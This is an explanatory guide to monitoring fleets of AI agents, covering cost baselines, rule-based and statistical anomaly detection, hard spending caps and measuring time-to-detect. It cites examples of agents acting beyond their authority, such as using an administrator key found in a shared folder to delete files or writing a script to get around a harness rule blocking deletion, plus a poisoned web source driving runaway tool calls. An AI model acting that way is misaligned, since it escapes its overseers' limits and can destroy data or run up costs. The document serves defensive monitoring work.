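# Anomaly detection for fleets of AI agents: monitoring cost and behaviour, and measuring time-to-detect

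## What a fleet monitor looks for

A fleet monitor is software that tracks an organisation's AI agents, compares their spending and behaviour with what is normal for that kind of task, and raises an alert when the difference is large enough. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. A fleet is all the agents an organisation runs at once, usually on several kinds of task. Organisations build monitors because they now run hundreds or thousands of agents, and their staff can follow only a few. Much of a monitor's value comes from detecting faults quickly, since a fault that lasts ten minutes usually does far less harm than one that lasts ten days.

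### Agents, runs and the bill

A run is one agent's work on one task, from start to stop. The model receives its instructions and the task, then replies with either an answer or a tool call, a structured request naming a tool and its inputs. The harness, which is ordinary software around the model, carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model for the next step. *TraceAegis* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in agents, lists two common ways to make tool calls: function calls and the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data.

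A trajectory is the recorded sequence of steps, tool calls and results in one run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms, and OpenAI's *Trace grading* describes a trace as the end-to-end log of decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps. Anthropic also points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. This matters for monitoring because an edit to the harness can change an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same.

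Language models read and write text in tokens, which are pieces about the length of a short word or less. Companies that sell access to the models generally charge by the token, with separate prices for input and output. A run costs more than its visible output suggests because the harness resends the whole history every round. If each round adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 tokens in the first round, 4,000 in the second, and 2,000 × k(k+1)/2 in total after k rounds. That is about 2.6 million tokens for 50 rounds and 10.1 million for 100. At an invented price of one dollar per million input tokens, doubling the run from 50 to 100 rounds raises the input cost from $2.55 to $10.10.

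Discounts for text the model has recently read (caching) reduce this cost but don't remove it. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 software-repair problems, four times each, and found that input tokens dominated the cost even with caching. Repairing code this way took roughly 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the absolute figures are probably out of date, but re-sending the history adds input tokens in any agent built this way.

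They also found that the same model's cost on the same problem varies between runs, which makes designing a monitor harder. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and at the extreme one run used 30 times the tokens of another. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a later study of coding agents, found a much smaller spread, a factor of 1.34, across reruns of identical task descriptions. These figures may not conflict, since 30 is the worst case among some 16,000 runs and 1.34 seems to describe an ordinary rerun. Either way, one run at double the usual cost is weak evidence that anything has gone wrong.

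### Why people cannot read every run

The email-security company Abnormal AI reports in *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness* that its email-classifying agents averaged 77,800 investigations a day between 29 September and 28 October 2026. If a person needed five minutes to read one trajectory, reading each day's trajectories would take about 810 people working eight-hour days.

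Anthropic's internal fleet is larger still. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026, and its monitors analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. One system checks each action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. Another examines activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a human. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they don't measure how much the monitors miss.

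Anthropic notes that manual review takes time, covers transcripts unevenly and tires reviewers, but still recommends reading a sample of transcripts every week because people notice subtle problems that automated checks miss.

Automation doesn't remove the constraint either. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that for a bank whose agents sign up new clients, keeping and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would cost more than is practical. They also cite Anthropic's finding that real-time classifiers, small models that check outputs for policy violations, can add over 20% to the cost of running a model. Someone still has to review the alerts, so monitoring is limited by both computing and human attention, and in a large fleet the attention usually runs out first.

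### Three kinds of trouble

It helps to keep three kinds of trouble apart, because they leave different marks in the records.

- **Runaway spend.** An agent whose database password has expired calls the database, gets an error, and repeats the identical call four hundred times overnight.
- **A change in behaviour.** An agent that matches invoices to orders used to pass one invoice in twenty to a clerk as doubtful, and after a model update it approves them all at the same cost per invoice.
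- **An action outside the agent's authority.** An agent with the job of summarising a contract finds an administrator's key in a shared folder and uses it to delete old files.

Runaway spend is the easiest to see because it shows up in the token count. AWS's customer guidance, *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns*, lists its usual forms as reasoning loops, storms of tool calls and growth in stored memory. The loop in the example is an extreme version of something agents do all the time. Bai and colleagues found that the more expensive runs on a problem contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file, and that models generally spent more on problems none of them could solve than on problems all of them could. They suggest this is because models cannot reliably recognise a hopeless task and stop. A monitor for runaway spend therefore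 has to detect the extreme end of a continuous range, with no natural threshold between waste and a fault.

A change in an agent's behaviour may leave its cost unchanged or even lower it. An agent that stops checking its work costs less to run, and a team watching only cost would mistake this for an improvement. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* gives further examples: a slowly rising rate of escalation to humans, a gradual increase in made-up answers, and a drift towards less capable tools. These changes appear in rates over many runs and may not be visible in any single run, so someone reading one trajectory at a time can easily miss them.

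A single action outside an agent's authority can be a fault, even if it costs a fraction of a cent. *TraceAegis* traces abnormal actions to two main sources, the user's request and the responses of tools. A user may ask for something the agent was never meant to do, such as running administrative commands, or the text that a tool returns may lead the agent to do something it normally wouldn't.

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes an opt-in monitoring service whose categories match these fairly well: resource exhaustion, agents that abandon their declared role, and abuse of privileges. In practice the categories overlap. An agent stuck in a loop of sending email is wasting money and probably exceeding its authority too.

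### Limits, rules and baselines

Three sorts of mechanism are available, and an organisation of any size will want all of them.

A hard limit stops a run when it reaches a fixed cap on spend, steps or calls, regardless of what is normal for the task. A cap of 60 calls would have stopped the database loop early in the night, without any historical data or anyone awake. But a hard limit misses problems that stay below the cap. Suppose a healthy run costs $2, the cap is $10, and a faulty new version costs $6 per run. At 1,000 runs a day, the organisation loses $4,000 a day without any run reaching the cap.

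Tightening the cap too far can keep agents from finishing tasks. AWS describes some teams that restrict agents this heavily and others that give them unlimited spending authority. The right cap is also hard to choose in advance. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, expert ratings of a problem's difficulty agreed only modestly with the tokens agents used on it (a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The models' forecasts of their own token use correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best, and were systematically too low. These are reasons to set hard limits loosely, so that they stop only disastrous spending, and to catch smaller excesses with a more sensitive method.

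A rule describes a known bad act, such as deleting files outside the agent's own folder or issuing a refund above $100, and fires when the act occurs. If the harness checks the rule before carrying out a tool call, it can prevent the act, which a billing alert or a weekly average cannot do. Rules work well for limiting what an agent is authorised to do, because an organisation can often list in advance what the agent must not touch. But a rule covers only the acts its writer anticipated, in the form the writer anticipated. This is a decades-old problem in computer security. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) calls such rules signatures, and notes that a signature looking for a malicious attachment by filename fails as soon as the attacker changes the name. An agent can get around a rule without ill intent. If the harness refuses a delete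 command, the agent may write a short script that deletes the files, and a rule that names only the command won't match the script.

Anomaly detection compares a measure, such as cost per run, with a baseline, which is the distribution of that measure over a period taken as normal. It flags departures from the baseline, so nobody has to describe the fault beforehand. In the invoice example, the share of invoices going to a clerk falls from 5% to zero. A detector tracking that share will flag the drop, even though every run stays within its limits and breaks no rule.

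The method needs a history of comparable runs. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* warns that generic thresholds produce either false alarms or missed detections, because normal behaviour differs so much between agents. The useful measure might be outbound email for a customer-support agent, commits and commands for a coding agent, and query volume for a data-analysis agent. Fleet monitors therefore keep a separate baseline for each task type, a class of tasks similar enough for their runs to be compared.

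Anomaly detection is poor at catching single improper acts, because one improper deletion among thousands of proper ones barely changes an average. It also tends to detect problems late. The service that Google Cloud describes analyses logs outside the agent's path, so it doesn't delay the agent, but it also can't stop the action it is analysing. To keep costs down, it runs statistical detectors first and analyses only the sessions they flag more closely.

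### An anomaly is not yet a fault

An anomaly is a departure from the baseline large enough to flag, and quite often nothing is wrong. A job that runs only at month-end will appear anomalous if the baseline covers only the first three weeks of the month. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* found that cutting a full task specification down to a plain prose description raised token spend by 29.7%. A department that starts writing shorter tickets could therefore raise its cost per run by almost a third with no fault in the agent. An alert about the increase would be a false alarm if the monitor is meant to detect broken agents, though the department might still want to know.

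The opposite error, missing a real fault, is harder to notice. If the invoice agent had approved every doubtful invoice since its first day, the baseline escalation rate would be zero and the detector would raise no alert for as long as the fault lasted. Tuning the detector can't fix this, so someone has to read a sample of runs from the baseline period and judge whether the work was good.

AWS recommends updating the baseline on a rolling basis, since one frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. But a baseline that adapts to legitimate change will also adapt to a fault that grows slowly enough. Scarfone and Mell describe attackers exploiting this by starting with a little malicious activity and increasing it so gradually that the system learns to treat it as normal. A team can keep an older baseline and compare it with the rolling one, which helps, but it also produces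 more alerts about harmless change.

### From onset to containment

Suppose the invoice fault begins when a new version goes live on a Monday morning. An invented timetable might run like this:

| Point in the sequence | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Monday 09:00 | The new version goes live and stops escalating doubtful invoices |
| First recorded trace | Monday 09:04 | The log shows a doubtful invoice approved |
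| Alert | Tuesday 15:00 | The detector flags the fall in escalations |
| Human recognition | Tuesday 16:30 | An engineer opens the alert and confirms the fault |
| Containment | Tuesday 17:00 | The engineer restores the old version |

Time-to-detect runs from onset to the first alert or report that a responder could act on, which took 30 hours in this case. Time-to-contain runs from detection until the fault stops doing harm, which took two hours. Most of the delay came after the first trace was recorded, because the detector needed almost 30 hours to collect enough runs to distinguish a real fall from chance. In another organisation, the detector might fire within the hour but the alert might then sit in a queue all weekend. That team needs better staffing more than a better detector, and it can only find this out by recording all five times. The order of events can also change. A supplier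 may phone before any alert fires, and the call counts as detection if someone can act on it. Measuring these intervals requires more exact rules for when the clock starts and stops.

Onset is the hardest of the five to establish, because usually nobody notices it at the time and investigators reconstruct it later. For containment, AWS notes that an agent can restart with the same identity and permissions if its process is stopped but its credentials are not revoked. AWS recommends first saving the agent's memory and pending operations as evidence, then revoking its credentials, then notifying the workflows that depend on it.

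Vendors make large claims about how soon they can alert a team after a problem starts. AWS says that proactive detection identifies rising agent costs "within minutes rather than days", but gives no supporting measurements. A team that wants a figure for its own fleet has to produce one. It makes sense to start by recording runs and building a baseline for each task type, since every detector depends on those records. Detectors for spend come next, then detectors for behaviour, which need more data and judgement. The team can then give a new agent version a small share of the work on one task type and compare it with the old version before going further. These steps need to be in place before the team measures time-to-detect, checks the method against a real incident, and asks whether the hours saved are worth the cost of monitoring.

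## Recording runs and building a baseline for each task type

The quality of a baseline depends on the records used to build it, so a team first has to decide what the harness should record for each run. Much of this data is already available. Providers return token counts with every model reply, and coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep a timestamped log of each session by default. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 4,300 of these logs from 43 developers and converted both products' formats into a single table with one row per step. A fleet's own records could reasonably use the same format.

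### What to record for each run

| Field | Why the monitor needs it |
|---|---|
| Agent and version | Ties a change in the numbers to a change in the model, instructions or harness |
| Task type | Decides which baseline applies |
| Tokens by kind | Explains why the cost moved |
| Cost | Gives the amount the organisation pays |
| Steps | Shows runs getting longer, even when caching keeps the bill down |
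| Tool calls, in order | Reveals loops and skipped checks |
| Retries | Often gives the first sign of a broken tool |
| Duration | Shows stalls, if the record separates model time, tool time and waiting for people |
| Outcome | Separates a cheap success from a cheap failure |
| Escalations | Shows an agent asking for help more or less often than it used to |

The version field has to include the model, because models differ so much in how many tokens they use that an unrecorded switch will look like a fault in the agent. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same problems, and the ranking held even on problems that every model solved.

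Each kind of token needs its own count because prices differ by a factor of up to 50. *FlowPlan* (2026), a study of how to make coding agents cheaper, counts four kinds: fresh input, input written to the provider's cache, input read from the cache, and output. At the list prices Zhu and colleagues used for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to 4.8 models, a million tokens of each cost $5, $6.25, $0.50 and $25, respectively. The median step in their data read about 119,000 tokens from the cache, added 875 and produced 214, at a cost of about 7 cents. If the cache has expired, the provider has to process the whole history again, and the same step costs about 75 cents even though the total number of tokens is the same. The cache in that price tier lasts five minutes, so a tool that slows from four minutes to six could multiply the cost of a run even if the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

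Total tokens can be a poor guide to cost. In an industrial trial, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026, *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*) ran a single agent and a team of specialised agents 60 times each on failed tests at a maker of network equipment. The single agent used more tokens in total but cost about half as much per run, roughly $0.07 against $0.15, because most of its tokens came from the cache.

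The input token count excludes cached tokens in Claude's logs but includes them in Codex's, so a script that adds input and cached tokens for both will count Codex's cached tokens twice. A run's total should also include tokens used by helper agents and separate review stages, as *FlowPlan* does in its accounting.

Recording the outcome matters because spending is a poor indicator of success. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy on a given problem levelled off as runs became more expensive. AWS suggests tracking cost per completed task, which can change even when cost per run doesn't. If runs cost $2.07 on average and the success rate falls from 80% to 60%, the cost per success rises from $2.59 to $3.45.

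Duration is easy to misread in sessions that involve people. In Zhu and colleagues' data, waiting for a human took up 92% of elapsed session time. The unit of record also matters, since a session can contain many requests. The average cost was about 16 times the median for sessions, but only about three times the median for requests. A fleet's records should usually have one row per task, with the steps stored beneath it.

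### Standard names for the fields

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for the records software emits while it runs. Its basic record is the span, which describes one operation with a start, an end and a set of named fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines names for most of the fields a monitor needs: the agent's name and version, the model requested and the model that responded, input and output tokens, tokens written to and read from the cache, and the type of any error. Definitions of task type and escalation vary between organisations, so a team should expect to add those fields itself.

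These names are still changing, and OpenTelemetry gives the document the status "Development", meaning that it isn't yet declared stable. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the provider-name field, version 1.40 added the cache fields and version 1.41 added reasoning tokens. The project then moved the conventions into their own repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the new repository had made no official release by 21 August. Wang wrote this for a vendor of AI gateways, but the advice to adopt the conventions and keep track of versions fits this history. A dashboard that reads an old field name may show a cost of zero after a library update, and that zero can enter a baseline unnoticed. Storing the convention's version with every record makes such a break easy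 to find.

The conventions make recording prompts and outputs optional, and a cost baseline doesn't need them. Zhu and colleagues published their logs with all message text removed, keeping only lengths, token counts, timestamps and pseudonyms, and those fields were enough for all their cost analysis. A team can therefore keep the numbers for years and delete the text, which may contain customers' data, much sooner.

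### How old the data is

A detector can't flag a problem before the data reaches it, and common data sources lag by anywhere from about a minute to two days. The harness has the cost of each step as soon as the reply arrives, so the delay depends on the team's own pipeline. However, OpenTelemetry software normally exports a span only when its operation has finished, so a monitor that reads one span per run won't detect an endless loop until something stops it. Recording a span for each step avoids this delay.

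A team can also use its provider's usage reports. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API*, a documentation page, says that data typically appears within five minutes of a request and that customers can query it once a minute. Token counts are available by the minute, but dollar costs only by the day, so a monitor that needs costs sooner has to multiply token counts by prices. (Anthropic now directs new customers to a successor interface.) The reports group usage by model, workspace or access key, but not by run. A team can get per-minute token counts for each task type by giving each type its own key.

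Billing data is much slower. AWS runs its Cost Anomaly Detection service about three times a day on data that can be 24 hours old, and warns that detection can take up to 24 hours after the usage. In November 2025, AWS changed the method to compare full 24-hour windows instead of incomplete calendar days (AWS, 2025). This removed a delay in the comparison, but not the delay in the billing data. Each further layer of processing adds more delay. Broadcom's *AWS cost data 48 hours behind* explains that its CloudHealth reporting tool processes AWS data in a nightly job, so the latest complete day a customer can see is two days old.

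| Source | Typical age of the data | Spend before a $50-an-hour fault is visible |
|---|---|---|
| The harness's own step records | Say, one minute | About $1 |
| Anthropic's usage reports | Five minutes | About $4 |
| AWS's billing detector | Up to 24 hours | Up to $1,200 |
| CloudHealth on AWS data | Two days | About $2,400 |

AWS recommends its billing detector as a backstop for agents, to catch gradual cost increases that operational metrics miss. But the detector doesn't cover products that AWS sells through its Marketplace, which, according to AWS's documentation, include Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock, AWS's model-hosting service. A fleet that runs on those models needs a separate budget alert.

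### Why a few runs cost so much

Costs per run are heavily skewed. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median session cost $0.61, the mean was $9.70, and the most expensive 1% of sessions each cost more than $178. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve, fits these figures well. A log-normal with the same median and mean would have a 90th percentile of about $12 and a 99th of $145, compared with measured values of $13.40 and $178.

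Those sessions mix trivial questions with days of work, so they overstate the spread within one task type. Experiments that repeat the same task show the lower end of that spread. *TokenCast* (2026), a study of forecasting token use, ran 48 tasks from four benchmarks eight or sixteen times each with GPT-5.4 and found a wide spread on all four. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeated each task ten times on a tidy and an untidy version of the same code, and warns that a difference of around 10% on one task may be noise.

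The log spread, which is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of cost, summarises such results in a single number. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically cost twice as much as the least expensive, which corresponds to a log spread of about 0.3. Their extreme ratio of 30 would almost never occur at that spread, so costs must vary far more on some problems than on others. They did find more variation on the expensive problems. A task type contains many different problems, which widens the spread further.

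*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, attributes the occasional expensive run to chance in the model's choices, the paths it explores and its attempts at repair. A wrong turn adds steps, and each later step re-reads everything the wrong turn left in the history. Effects that multiply in this way tend to produce skewed, log-normal costs rather than the bell curve that additive effects tend to produce.

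### An invented fleet

The remaining examples use an invented fleet of 2,000 runs a day. Its costs are log-normal, with spreads chosen to fall between those of the repeated-task experiments and the mixed sessions.

| Task type | Runs a day | Median cost | Log spread | Mean cost | 99th percentile | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice matching | 1,200 | $0.20 | 0.5 | $0.23 | $0.64 | $272 |
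| Code repair | 600 | $1.50 | 0.8 | $2.07 | $9.65 | $1,239 |
| Open research | 200 | $6.00 | 1.0 | $9.89 | $61.44 | $1,978 |

The mean of a log-normal cost is the median times e^(s²/2), where s is the log spread. For open research, the mean is $6 × e^0.5, or $9.89. The whole fleet spends about $3,490 a day, an average of about $1.75 per run.

Means and standard deviations work badly on costs like these. For open research the standard deviation is $12.97, so three standard deviations above the mean is $48.80. If costs followed a normal distribution, about one run in 740 would exceed that. In fact nearly one healthy run in 55 does, or between three and four a day. Three standard deviations below the mean is a negative cost, so a check at that distance could never flag suspiciously cheap runs.

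A single bad run can also ruin the baseline. Suppose a 28-day baseline contains 33,600 runs, and in one of them an invoice agent loops overnight and spends $400. The mean rises by only 5%, but the standard deviation rises from $0.12 to $2.19, so a later run at 20 times the usual cost looks unremarkable. On a logarithmic scale, the same bad run raises the standard deviation only from 0.500 to 0.502.

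Taking logarithms makes the skewed cost distribution close to a bell curve, and equal steps on the log scale are equal percentage changes. Percentiles are the alternative when the costs aren't log-normal. One extreme value, whatever its size, barely changes the median or the 95th percentile of 33,600 runs. Percentiles need more data, though, especially far out in the tail.

The team still needs the mean to track spending, since the bill is the mean cost per run times the number of runs, and a median can hide an expensive minority. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) measured how token use changed when agents were given packaged instructions for a task. The median was 1.09 times the original, but the mean was 1.91 times, and one task used 22 times as many tokens. A fault that affects one run in fifty could likewise raise the mean while barely changing the median. It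 makes sense to record the median, a high percentile and the mean for each task type, and to compare logarithms when testing for a change.

### When the mix of work changes

Suppose 200 of the daily runs move from invoice matching to open research, perhaps because a department has started a new project. The fleet still makes 2,000 runs and every agent works as before, but the daily bill rises from about $3,490 to $5,423, and the mean cost per run rises 55%, from about $1.75 to $2.71. Chance differences between runs would normally move the fleet's daily mean by only about 9 cents, so a detector monitoring that mean would almost certainly raise an alert.

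A change in the mix can also hide a real fault. If the research agents start costing twice as much on the day that demand for research halves, and invoice runs replace the missing research runs, the fleet's mean cost is $1.76. Nobody looking only at that average would notice that the research agents' cost had doubled.

Separate baselines solve both problems. To give managers a single figure to follow, the team can take an average of each type's current mean, weighted in fixed proportions, here 1,200 to 600 to 200. That figure stays at about $1.75 in the first case and rises to $2.73 in the second. The number of runs of each type is also worth charting separately, because a dispatcher that starts labelling invoices as research is faulty too.

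### How finely to divide the work

The mix of work can also shift within a task type. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) found that agents can spend far more tokens when they write in a less common programming language, though its tests used self-contained problems and not large codebases. Suppose half the fleet's code repairs are in a language with a median cost of $1.00 and half are in one with a median of $2.25. If the second language's share grows to 80%, the mean cost of code repair rises by 23% even though nothing is wrong. Giving each language its own baseline removes that false alarm. It also cuts the log spread from 0.8 to about 0.7, which makes real changes easier to see.

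But splitting a task type leaves fewer runs for each baseline. Over 28 days the fleet makes 5,600 research runs, enough to estimate the median to within about 3%. If those runs are split evenly into 40 topics, each topic has 140. The margin grows to about 18%, and only one or two runs lie above the 99th percentile, too few to locate it. Each extra baseline is also another source of false alarms. As a rule of thumb, a split is worth making when it noticeably narrows the spread and leaves each part with at least a few hundred runs.

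The team should divide runs by something available to the harness before the run starts, such as the language, the customer or the size of the input file. If the team sorts runs by how many steps they took, a looping agent's run ends up in the "long task" group, where its cost looks normal. Human estimates of difficulty are also available beforehand, but they predict token use too weakly to help much.

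### How long the baseline should be

AWS advises collecting two to four weeks of cost and behaviour data before relying on a detector. It gives no measurements to support this range, but the range is sensible. A busy task type has plenty of runs within days; invoice matching, for example, produces 16,800 in two weeks. The extra time helps capture variation between days, since Mondays may differ from Fridays and two weeks contain only two of each. Even four weeks usually include only one month-end, so a team that handles invoices should mark those days and compare them with earlier month-ends once it has data for some.

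The baseline should normally start after the last major change to the agent, even if that leaves it short. If the agent changed three weeks ago, a four-week baseline mixes runs from two versions of the agent and fits neither. Running the old and new versions at the same time and comparing them is a separate method that avoids much of this problem.

A new agent has no history for an anomaly detector to use. AWS's billing detector, for example, needs 10 days of usage data before it can flag anything. During this period the team has to rely mainly on hard limits, but it can also estimate spending from test runs. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* found that a single test run costing eleven cents predicted spending on a new task, under other descriptions and effort settings, with a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without any measurement. That result applies to individual tasks, whereas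 a baseline for a task type needs a sample of tasks. Running the agent on 50 past tasks before launch would estimate the median cost to within about 25%, if the log spread of costs is 0.8.

The team can also borrow a baseline from the most similar task type and let the new agent's own runs gradually replace it:

estimated log cost = (n × own average + k × borrowed average) / (n + k)

Both averages are of logarithms, n is the number of runs so far, and k is the number of runs the borrowed baseline counts as. Suppose a new code-migration agent borrows the $1.50 median from code repair with k set to 4, and its first 20 runs have a typical cost of $2.40. The estimate is then $2.22. After 200 runs at the same level, it is $2.38, and the borrowed median has little effect. A small k is suitable when the two task types are only loosely similar. Someone should read a good share of these early runs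 before the team treats them as normal.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

A fixed baseline covers one chosen period until someone replaces it, while a rolling baseline covers the most recent days and moves forward daily. AWS suggests weekly rolling windows for agents that a team is still changing often, and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. Rolling windows save work and adapt to harmless changes, but faults also become part of the baseline.

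Suppose a fault makes code repair 1% more expensive every day, perhaps because a memory file keeps growing. After 70 days the cost has doubled. A rolling baseline rises along with it, so the gap between today's cost and the baseline settles at a constant size and never grows:

| Baseline | Gap the detector sees | Gap relative to one day's chance variation |
|---|---|---|
| Previous 7 days | 4% | 1.2 times |
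| Previous 14 days | 8% | 2.3 times |
| Previous 28 days | 16% | 4.4 times |
| 28 days, ending a week ago | 24% | 6.5 times |
| Fixed before the fault, on day 70 | 101% | 21 times |

With 600 runs a day and a log spread of 0.8, chance alone moves the typical daily cost by about 3.3%. The weekly window leaves a gap barely larger than that, so the doubling could pass unnoticed. Tasks that arrive together tend to be alike, so real daily costs vary more than this calculation allows, and the doubling is somewhat harder to detect in every row.

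A rolling baseline also absorbs a sudden fault if nobody acts on it in time. When costs jump by 30%, a baseline calculated over 28 days includes half the increase after two weeks and all of it after four. If an engineer then repairs the fault, costs fall 23% below the baseline and the detector flags the repair as an anomaly.

A team that keeps both kinds of baseline can use the rolling one, with the latest week left out, for daily alerts. It can use the fixed one for weekly or monthly comparisons, where a slow response matters less and someone has time to work out why costs have changed. The team should keep runs affected by confirmed faults out of both baselines, and should replace the fixed one only after a person has read a sample of recent runs and can explain why they differ from it.

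## Detecting unusual spend

*AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, includes a case study of an accounting agent that ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges in less than an hour. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, the agent fell into a loop, made more than 15,000 expensive API calls (requests to another program) and disrupted live business transactions, with no attacker involved. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, adds that a formatting tool failed on a corrupted empty value in a ledger and the agent kept trying to correct it. That detail comes second-hand from a small vendor's newsletter and deserves some caution, but a corrupted value is quite an ordinary trigger.

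The loop cost at least $830 a minute. A monitor using provider reports five minutes old would have undercounted the spend by more than $4,000 throughout.

Other faults add too little to the cost of each run for anyone to notice. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released a change to Claude Code meant to make resuming a session after an hour's break cheaper, by clearing the model's old reasoning once. As Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains, a bug made the software clear the reasoning on every later turn too. The requests no longer matched the text in the cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers' usage limits ran out faster than expected. Anthropic did not catch the bug in code reviews, automated tests or use by its own staff, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic credits its users' reports with finding the problem, which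 it fixed on 10 April, 15 days after the release. It gives no figure for the extra cost.

These two faults need different detectors. The accounting loop ended before anyone could calculate an hourly average, while the caching bug may have shown up only as a modest rise in spend across many sessions.

### Hard limits

Of the methods in this section, only a hard limit could have stopped the accounting agent early. At its average spending rate, a cap of $500 per run would have ended the loop after about 36 seconds, if the harness added up the cost itself and checked the total before each call. A cap that relies on billing data could act a day late. The agent also averaged more than four calls a second, so many of them probably ran in parallel. Parallel branches and helper agents should share one budget, because otherwise each can stay under its own cap while the run's total far exceeds the intended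 limit.

The security company Forcepoint simulated a related problem, in which a poisoned web source keeps giving a research agent more topics to look up. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* reports that an agent without limits made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. An agent with a call budget, a limit on how deep it could follow topics and an automatic stop made one call, for $0.02. Forcepoint chose both the 500-call ceiling and the price per call, so the 500-to-1 ratio doesn't measure how much limits save. The simulation also doesn't show how the limits affect normal work, and an agent that stops after one lookup has probably done very little research.

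A team needs caps on the cost of each run and on the day's total, as well as on each request. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, describes sessions in which the cost of a turn climbs from about $0.001 to $0.50 by turn 100. Each request stays within its limit, but many such sessions together cost hundreds of dollars. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) adds to these caps a maximum number of loop iterations, a time limit for each agent, and a warning at 80% of the daily budget.

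The right spending cap for a run depends on how much the cost of healthy runs varies. In the invented fleet of 2,000 runs a day, a cap at 25 times the median cost would be $5 for invoice matching, $37.50 for code repair and $150 for open research. Healthy invoice runs would almost never exceed their cap by chance, but a healthy code-repair run would do so about once every two months, and a healthy research run about once every eight days. Raising the research cap to $300 would reduce that to once every three or four months. When a run reaches its cap, the harness should save the agent's work and pass the task to a person, since stopping an accounting agent halfway could leave only half of its entries posted.

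A daily cap is easier to set because totals vary less. Open research costs $1,978 on an average day, with random variation of only about $180. Spending would reach a $4,000 cap only if demand doubled or something broke. The cap would then stop healthy runs along with faulty ones, so the warning at 80% is useful.

Some spending never passes through the harness. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a thief who used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, costing nearly a million dollars. Caps inside the harness can't stop this, so the team also needs a spending cap on each key, which Forcepoint recommends. Another group of thieves tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. A team could find such requests by subtracting the tokens in its own run records from the tokens in the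 provider's usage report. Any lasting difference means that something outside the fleet is using the key or that the records are incomplete.

### Multiples of the average

The next simplest detector raises an alert when a measure exceeds some multiple of its usual average. AWS suggests four such thresholds for agents:

| Problem | Suggested threshold |
|---|---|
| Reasoning loop | Tokens at 5 times the session average |
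| Storm of tool calls | Calls at 3 times the baseline rate |
| Growth in stored memory | Doubling within an hour |
| Cost of a workflow with several agents | 2 times the historical average |

AWS calls these "reasonable initial thresholds" but cites no test of them. A team should check them against its own records before relying on them. The table below shows why, giving the number of healthy runs per day in the invented fleet that would exceed each multiple of the mean cost for their task type.

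| Task type | Above 2 times the mean | Above 5 times the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice matching | 61 | 0.3 |
| Code repair | 62 | 4.8 |
| Open research | 23 | 3.5 |
| Whole fleet | 146 | 8.6 |

A threshold of five times the average is usable for invoice matching but produces several false alarms a day for each of the other two types, because their costs are more skewed. A threshold of twice the average produces too many false alarms to be useful for single runs of any type. If the team instead applies it to the typical cost across all code repair runs in each hour, chance variation will trigger an alert less than once in ten years, so nearly every alert will be real. But the team will miss a fault that raises the cost of code repair by 50%, which would add about $620 a day.

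Multiples are still useful as a first detector because they need almost no statistics and some faults are very large. In a story summarised by ZenML, the company GetOnStack says two of its agents kept asking each other for clarification for 11 days, running up a $47,000 bill. The story comes from a post promoting the company's own product, and the weekly costs it lists ($127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400) total only about $25,700. If those weekly figures are right, an alert set at twice the previous week's spending would have fired by the end of the second week, after about $1,000.

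### Bands of two or three standard deviations

Fixed multiples don't account for how much a measure normally varies. A band does this by setting the threshold a chosen number of standard deviations from the baseline. AWS recommends two for a warning and three for a critical alert. For skewed costs, the band should be centred on the average logarithm of the cost over many runs.

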